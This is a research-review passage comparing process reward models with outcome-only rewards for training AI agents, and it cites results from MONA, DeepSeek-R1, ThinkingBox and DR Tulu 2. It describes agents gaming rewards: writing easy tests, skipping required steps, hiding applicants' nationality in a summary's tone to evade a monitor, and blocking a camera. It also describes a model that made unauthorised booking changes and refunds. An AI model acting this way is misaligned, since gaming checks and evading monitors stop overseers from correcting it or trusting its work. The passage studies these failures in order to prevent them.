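Retraining the PRM in each round has the best evidence. In Choudhury's main experiment, the success rate levelled off within each round, then rose again after he collected new attempts and trained a new PRM. Retraining corrects the scores of actions the agent has recently learned to prefer, because the new data includes their real results. The experiment had no control agent trained for equally long on the first PRM, but success was already levelling off with that PRM, so longer training would probably not have produced the same gains.

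The evidence for a drift penalty is weaker, because Choudhury does not compare penalty strengths. He also writes that he controlled for drift in the over-optimisation test, so the penalty he used did not prevent the fall from 82% to 70%.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, raise a more basic objection to such penalties. Distance from the starting policy does not measure how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. A very harmful change to the agent's text can be smaller than a harmless one.

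More data should help with the second cause, and Choudhury trained PRMs on both 10,000 and 70,000 attempts to test this. But he shows the score and the success rate together only for 10,000 attempts, so the benefit of more data hasn't been measured.

Checking real success during training is a more direct remedy. Choudhury's procedure keeps whichever version of the agent does best on validation tasks, which limits the damage but does not improve the PRM. It also requires a success check, which he notes is difficult to run often enough at scale.

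Qiu and colleagues calculate an attempt's reward by giving equal weight to its outcome and the average of the PRM's scores for its steps. If the PRM's score for the last step disagrees with the outcome, the outcome replaces it. With a pass-or-fail outcome, every successful attempt gets more than 0.5 and every failed one gets less, so the PRM's scores only affect how attempts with the same result rank against each other.

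An agent trained this way answered 78.7% of the questions in DABench and 64.8% in TableBench, better than one trained on outcomes alone. Because the step scores are averaged, an agent could still raise its score by adding easy, correct steps. If one of four steps scores 0 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.75, and adding four steps that each score 1 raises it to 0.875. Qiu and colleagues do not report this behaviour.

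### When the success check is wrong

If a program picks the successful attempts for RFT and supplies the reward for PPO, neither method has a learned step score for the agent to exploit. But the agent can still exploit faults in the program. If the mug task's check tests only whether there is a mug on the shelf, the agent can skip the washing and still pass. RFT then trains the agent to copy the attempts that skip it, and PPO makes them more likely.

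A PRM trained on this check has the same fault. It is trained to predict the probability of passing, so it would give a high score to skipping the washing. The agent could learn the shortcut sooner with a PRM, because the PRM rewards the exact step where the agent takes it.

In mathematics, checking the final answer has a similar fault, because it accepts wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right number. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens. For each model, people checked the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems for wrong steps. In the table, training on correct answers means repeated RFT. In the ORM rows, the model instead learns from the solution that the ORM scored highest out of 96, and in the PRM row a PRM picks each step from 96 candidates. At test time, every model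 also used a reward model to select its final solution.

| Starting model | Training | Correct answers with a wrong step | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | on correct answers | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Prompted with five examples | on ORM scores | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| SFT on human solutions | on correct answers | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| SFT on human solutions | on ORM scores | 3.4% | 12.7% |
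| SFT on human solutions | on PRM scores | 3.8% | 12.9% |

Uesato and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 12.4% and 3.8%, but those two models also started differently. Among the models that first learned from human solutions, the source of the score made almost no difference to the reasoning. Imitating good reasoning seems to have protected them from most of the harm of training on answers alone. The 12.4% is also very uncertain, because it falls to 2.1% if only the mistakes that both readers noticed are counted and rises to 22.8% if those that either noticed are counted.

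The ORM was trained only on final answers, yet its scores matched people's judgements of the steps more closely than they matched the outcomes it was trained to predict. In grade-school mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so predicting whether the answer will be right is close to judging whether the steps are right. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to their dataset.

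Lightman and colleagues show that reward models improve when their training labels come from a better check. They trained small ORMs on the same solutions, labeled either by an automatic check of the final answer or by a large PRM that could also reject bad reasoning. The ORMs trained on the large PRM's labels were noticeably better at picking correct solutions, and a small PRM trained on the large PRM's step labels was better still.

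An agent can also do damage that a success check does not test for. *CUARewardBench* (2025) takes tasks from OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark with scripts that check success, and replaces the scripts' verdicts with human ones. The human verdicts also account for harmful, unintended changes to the computer. People also labelled bad actions within successful attempts.

### Forecasts and approval

The PRMs in both AgentPRM methods predict outcomes. Another kind of PRM learns from people who judge whether a step is acceptable. Their scores often agree, but they differ when a harmful step leads to success.

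Suppose a customer tells an airline agent that they qualify for a refund. The agent can look up the booking or take the customer's word and pay. If looking it up leads to success 70% of the time and paying at once leads to success 95% of the time, a perfect forecast of success gives the careless step the higher score. Sampling more attempts won't correct this, because the forecast is already accurate. A person who thinks paying without checking is unacceptable can give that step a low score whatever happens next. Fan, Chen and colleagues describe a similar mistake in their benchmark, where an agent accepts a user's claim without using a tool to verify it.

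A developer could make the success check fail any attempt with an unverified refund, and the forecast would then penalise the careless step too. But the developer would have to anticipate the harm and find a way to detect it automatically. Human approval can catch a problem that nobody wrote into the check, if the person recognises it.

Human labels can include some forecasting too. Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first "major mistake", meaning either incorrect information or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. They also showed them a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the final answer but no reference solution, to avoid favouring one route to the answer.

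Labels computed from continuations, by contrast, depend entirely on results. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes them as still "anchored to the final target" and says they can be less reliable than labels from people or language models.

Lightman and colleagues argue that supervising steps is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, but they did not test this by training a model on their PRM's scores. Farquhar and colleagues trained models on step-level rewards and found that approving each step is not enough with ordinary reinforcement learning.

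### Exploits that take several steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with all the rewards that follow it. An agent can therefore learn to take a step that looks acceptable now because it makes a later reward easier to exploit. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, removes this incentive by training each step only on its own reward:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a\big[\,r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)\,\big]$$

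Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn steps that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that was rewarded for passing them. A separate language model call rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering every case. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write simple tests that poor code could pass. Its total reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. When trained using MONA with the same rewards, Gemini got a lower total reward but wrote better code.

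In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor missed this because it looked for mentions of nationality. The model trained with MONA did not hide nationality in this way.

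They then replaced the overseer's approval with a forecast. After the model wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result became the summary's reward. The tone of the summaries again varied with nationality, even though each step still trained only on its own reward. The frozen copy responded to tone, so slanted summaries received higher rewards.

The online DPO updates in AgentPRM (Cornell) train each step only on that step's score, as MONA does. But AgentPRM's score comes from what happened after similar steps in earlier attempts, so it can favour a step that sets up a later exploit. Farquhar and colleagues rule out this kind of automatic step label for that reason. Web-Shepherd is closer to MONA's approval, because it learned from experts' choices and scores an action before the agent carries it out.

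An agent trained with MONA will not learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. MONA also does not prevent exploits that take a single step, such as code that hard-codes the answers the tests expect. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. Their language-model experiments had only two steps per attempt, far fewer than most agent tasks require.

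They also tested a longer task, a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analysed their published PPO results. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

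Heath then replaced the perfect approval with learned models, which are closer to what a developer would have. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. He trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to do either. He also trained the approval models on examples labelled as intended or exploitative, which developers can provide only for exploits they already know about.

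## What developers of large agents report

Most of the agents in the experiments above have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Technical reports from developers of much larger models describe training at a scale that few academic groups can afford. Developers seldom train the same large model twice to compare two rewards, so their reports give evidence that a method works adequately, but less evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

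### DeepSeek's objections

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and labels from people do not scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model finds ways to score well without doing the task better. Retraining the PRM takes compute and complicates the whole process.

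DeepSeek says that a PRM is good at ranking finished responses and can help guide a search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the extra compute. It also cautions that its failures do not prove that PRMs can't work. The passage gives no success rates, model sizes or amounts of training data, so outsiders cannot judge how good the PRM was.

These objections come from work on mathematics and code, and some apply to agents more than others. Steps are easy to define for agents, because each action and the observation after it form one. Labelling steps is still hard, but an agent's PRM can learn to estimate the chance of success from outcomes, though this requires the attempts described earlier. The reward hacking objection applies fully to agents. Choudhury's ALFWorld agent, for example, got worse at the task while its PRM score kept rising.

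For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek avoided outcome reward models as well as process reward models. It relied on rules instead, such as comparing the answer with a known one or running the code against tests. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no such rules, so it trained reward models for them. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

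Using only rule-based rewards, GRPO raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek-R1, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. The model also learned to check its work and try other approaches, although no reward was specifically for either. Outcome rewards can therefore improve the intermediate steps of a solution. But the run used about 5.3 million responses (10,400 updates on 512 responses each), while Feng and colleagues trained their ALFWorld agents on 19,200 attempts. If a PRM mainly reduces noise, DeepSeek may have tested PRMs in the setting where they help least.

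DeepSeek-R1 was also barely an agent, since it could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took too long. R1 solved 49.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base. The gap was larger in mathematics, where DeepSeek used reinforcement learning heavily. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and V3 scored 39.2%.

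Moonshot AI presented its Kimi k1.5 model in the same month. It had trained the model without PRMs, value models or tree search, and described this as a simpler approach. Lin and colleagues cite both DeepSeek and Moonshot as reporting failures with PRMs. DeepSeek did, but Moonshot reported only that it left PRMs out, which is weaker evidence against them than trying them and dropping them.

### The reply about wasted steps

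QLASS (Lin et al.) argues that agents nevertheless need PRMs. Agents often repeat a query or reason in circles, and a single reward at the end cannot show which steps were wasted.

This is true of one attempt but less so of many. Under a step limit, an agent that loops will fail more often, so training on outcomes should gradually discourage loops. A reward that shrinks with every step, as in BabyAI, also discourages loops that don't cause failure. But if an agent wastes steps and still always succeeds at a pass-or-fail task, all of its attempts earn 1, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. A PRM could still favour the shorter route, but only if its scores discount later rewards or otherwise penalise delay.

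The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. Lin and colleagues mainly use their PRM to choose actions at run time, which is close to the use that DeepSeek concedes. DeepSeek objects to using a PRM as the reward in a long training run, which the QLASS results do not address.

### Imitation before, between and after

Large developers have long combined these update methods. In 2023, Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with several rounds of rejection sampling and then with PPO, using reward models trained on human preferences. DeepSeek used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning and mixed the selected solutions with ordinary writing and question-answering data.

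Imitation training for agents often starts with synthetic attempts. *Kimi K2* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes a system that creates tools, agents and tasks, then generates demonstrations of tool use whose correctness it can verify. This resembles RFT, although the demonstrations need not come from the model being trained. In the reinforcement learning stage, some rewards come from verifiable results. For open-ended tasks, the model judges its own outputs against a rubric (a list of criteria).

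The Institute of Foundation Models, at a university in Abu Dhabi, used imitation before and after reinforcement learning. Its report *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six open models released in November 2026.

| Model | Main stages after pre-training |
|---|---|
| 375B flagship | further training on documents, code and agent attempts; reinforcement learning of five experts; merging of their weights; SFT |
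| 3.7B and 7B | much the same, followed by preference training against loops |
| 0.9B | further training; alternating reinforcement learning on mathematics and code; two more experts; merging; distillation from several teachers |

The flagship's five experts specialised in search, knowledge work, tool use, science, and both following instructions and declining to answer when appropriate. Each expert acted in an environment, such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. SFT came last because the merged model still had gaps, such as trouble with unfamiliar formats for agent tasks. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and SFT took 8.6 days.

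Extensive training on long tasks made the 3.7B and 7B models prone to repetitive loops, a fault similar to the one Lin and colleagues describe. The institute added a short stage of preference training, with pairs drawn from the models' own looping outputs. This corrects a local fault without a general PRM, which is feasible because repetition is much easier to detect than a badly chosen search query.

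The 0.9B model received detailed feedback through on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own responses and learns to match stronger models' probabilities for each token. This provides a signal throughout the response without a PRM, but only where a stronger model exists to learn from.

Other developers have put most of their effort into the training tasks. For *Tmax* (2026), researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) generated 13,565 command-line environments, controlling their difficulty and variety, and rewarded the agent only for outcomes. Their 9B agent scored highest among open models under 10 billion parameters on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The same recipe improved results on software repair and the AIME math exam, which were outside the training domain.

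### ThinkingBox and the final state of a database

Microsoft's ThinkingBox trains agents for office work such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe a sandbox in which the agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows a company policy and uses tools that change a database. When the attempt ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state. The reward is

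$$R = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i, \qquad c_i \in \{0,1\}$$

where each $c_i$ is one of the task's $m$ checks. A missing update, a change to the wrong record or an unnecessary extra change makes the whole reward 0. Any sequence of actions that leads to the correct state earns 1. The separate checks could also provide partial credit, but Li and colleagues trained on the all-or-nothing result.

They used GRPO with eight attempts per task. To make mixed results likely, they first estimated the untrained model's success rate on each task and kept only tasks with an estimated rate of at least 8% but less than 90%. All eight attempts fail about half the time at a success rate of 8%, and all eight succeed 43% of the time at 90%. For the main run, 187 tasks remained, none from the test set, and the program replaced any group whose attempts all had the same result.

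This selection reduces the need for step scores, but the agent never practises on the hardest tasks, where a PRM might have given it a way to start.

The main run fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B for 50 updates, using about 7,200 attempts, not counting discarded groups. On the 507 test tasks, with 20 attempts at each, the model's success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, a gain of about four standard errors. Li and colleagues point out that the trained model did better than GPT-6 Astra, but only by 2.5 points, or about one standard error. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5%.

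Consistency improved more. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that the number of tasks the model solved in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. The paper also gives the untrained model's figure as 10.9%, or about 55 tasks, so the gain may be smaller. Before training, the model had solved 89% of the tasks at least once. Outcome rewards suit this situation well because the agent can already find a good solution and mainly needs to repeat it.

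One test task shows how an outcome check can catch a careless step. A traveller asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the untrained model made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. After training, it left the booking and payments untouched in all 20. The database check penalised the unauthorised change without a PRM, but only because whoever defined the correct final state had accounted for the approval policy.

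The check can also be too lenient, because it ignores what the agent tells the user in 477 of the 507 tasks. In those tasks, an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly would still pass, so a reward based on this kind of check gives it no reason to report accurately.

Training helped a weaker model less reliably. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 5.7% to 13.3%, but still solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in three of the five business areas. The model's size may not be the only cause, because Li and colleagues trained it with a lighter method that updates only a small set of added weights. All three training runs used the same all-or-nothing reward, so the results show that such a reward can improve an agent, but don't rule out that step scores would have helped too.

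### DR Tulu 2 and cheaper attempts

Outcome-based training needs many fresh attempts, which are expensive when each one may involve hundreds of web searches. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, reduced that cost by building a local copy of the relevant part of the web:

1. A research agent explores a collection of documents, starting from a seed such as a user's question.
2. It uses what it finds to write a training question and a verifier for the answer.
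3. The system predicts which searches an agent would make and downloads suitable pages once.
4. A new agent trains on the question by reinforcement learning, searching only the local collection.

The new agent started from Qwen3.5-4B and was trained on web search, finance and science without imitating a stronger model's attempts. It averaged 49.3 on ten research benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent. Qwen3.5-397B, which is nearly 100 times as large as the new agent, scored less than a point higher.

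Chen and colleagues also directly compared the training environments. Accuracy on the live web was 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training with live searches and 38.2% after training in the local copy. Using the local copy cut the cost of searching from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average wait for searches in each attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

One argument for PRMs is that they help an agent learn more from each attempt. This argument is weaker when attempts are cheaper, because a developer can spend the same money on more attempts and score only their outcomes. Not every developer can do this, since an agent that works with real customers or laboratory equipment may have no realistic simulation to train in.

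In DR Tulu 2, the agent that writes a verifier explores the source documents first, so it has information that the agent in training must discover. SWEET-RL gave its critic similar extra information in the form of a reference solution. DR Tulu 2 supplies the information through the verifier, which suggests that developers can use privileged information without turning it into step scores.

DeepSeek, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning on its 7B and 16B models produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. A 32B model reached 47.0% after reinforcement learning, but 72.6% after being trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Reinforcement learning alone may have worked for Chen and colleagues because their tasks were different or because they started from a much newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. A developer deciding whether to begin with imitation should test the current model instead of relying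 on advice from early 2025.

### Why a recipe may leave out a PRM

Some developers may leave out a PRM because it failed, as DeepSeek did. Others may never try one, for practical reasons. Each new kind of task may need its own PRM, since PRMs built for mathematics or websites did no better than guessing on tool calls. A PRM may also need retraining as the agent improves, while a program that checks a database does not. For a developer with many checkable tasks, adding more of them may be easier than building a PRM.

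The six open recipes are also a small sample, biased towards successful runs. Any two of them differ in base model, tasks, amount of training and reward, so comparing their scores does not show which reward works better. The leading closed developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish full training recipes, so outsiders do not know whether the strongest agents were trained with step scores.

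Outside groups could now run a better test using open releases. Microsoft has published the ThinkingBox sandbox and its training code, and the Institute of Foundation Models has published checkpoints from every stage of K2-Horizon. A group could train two copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks, one with outcome rewards alone and the other with step scores added.
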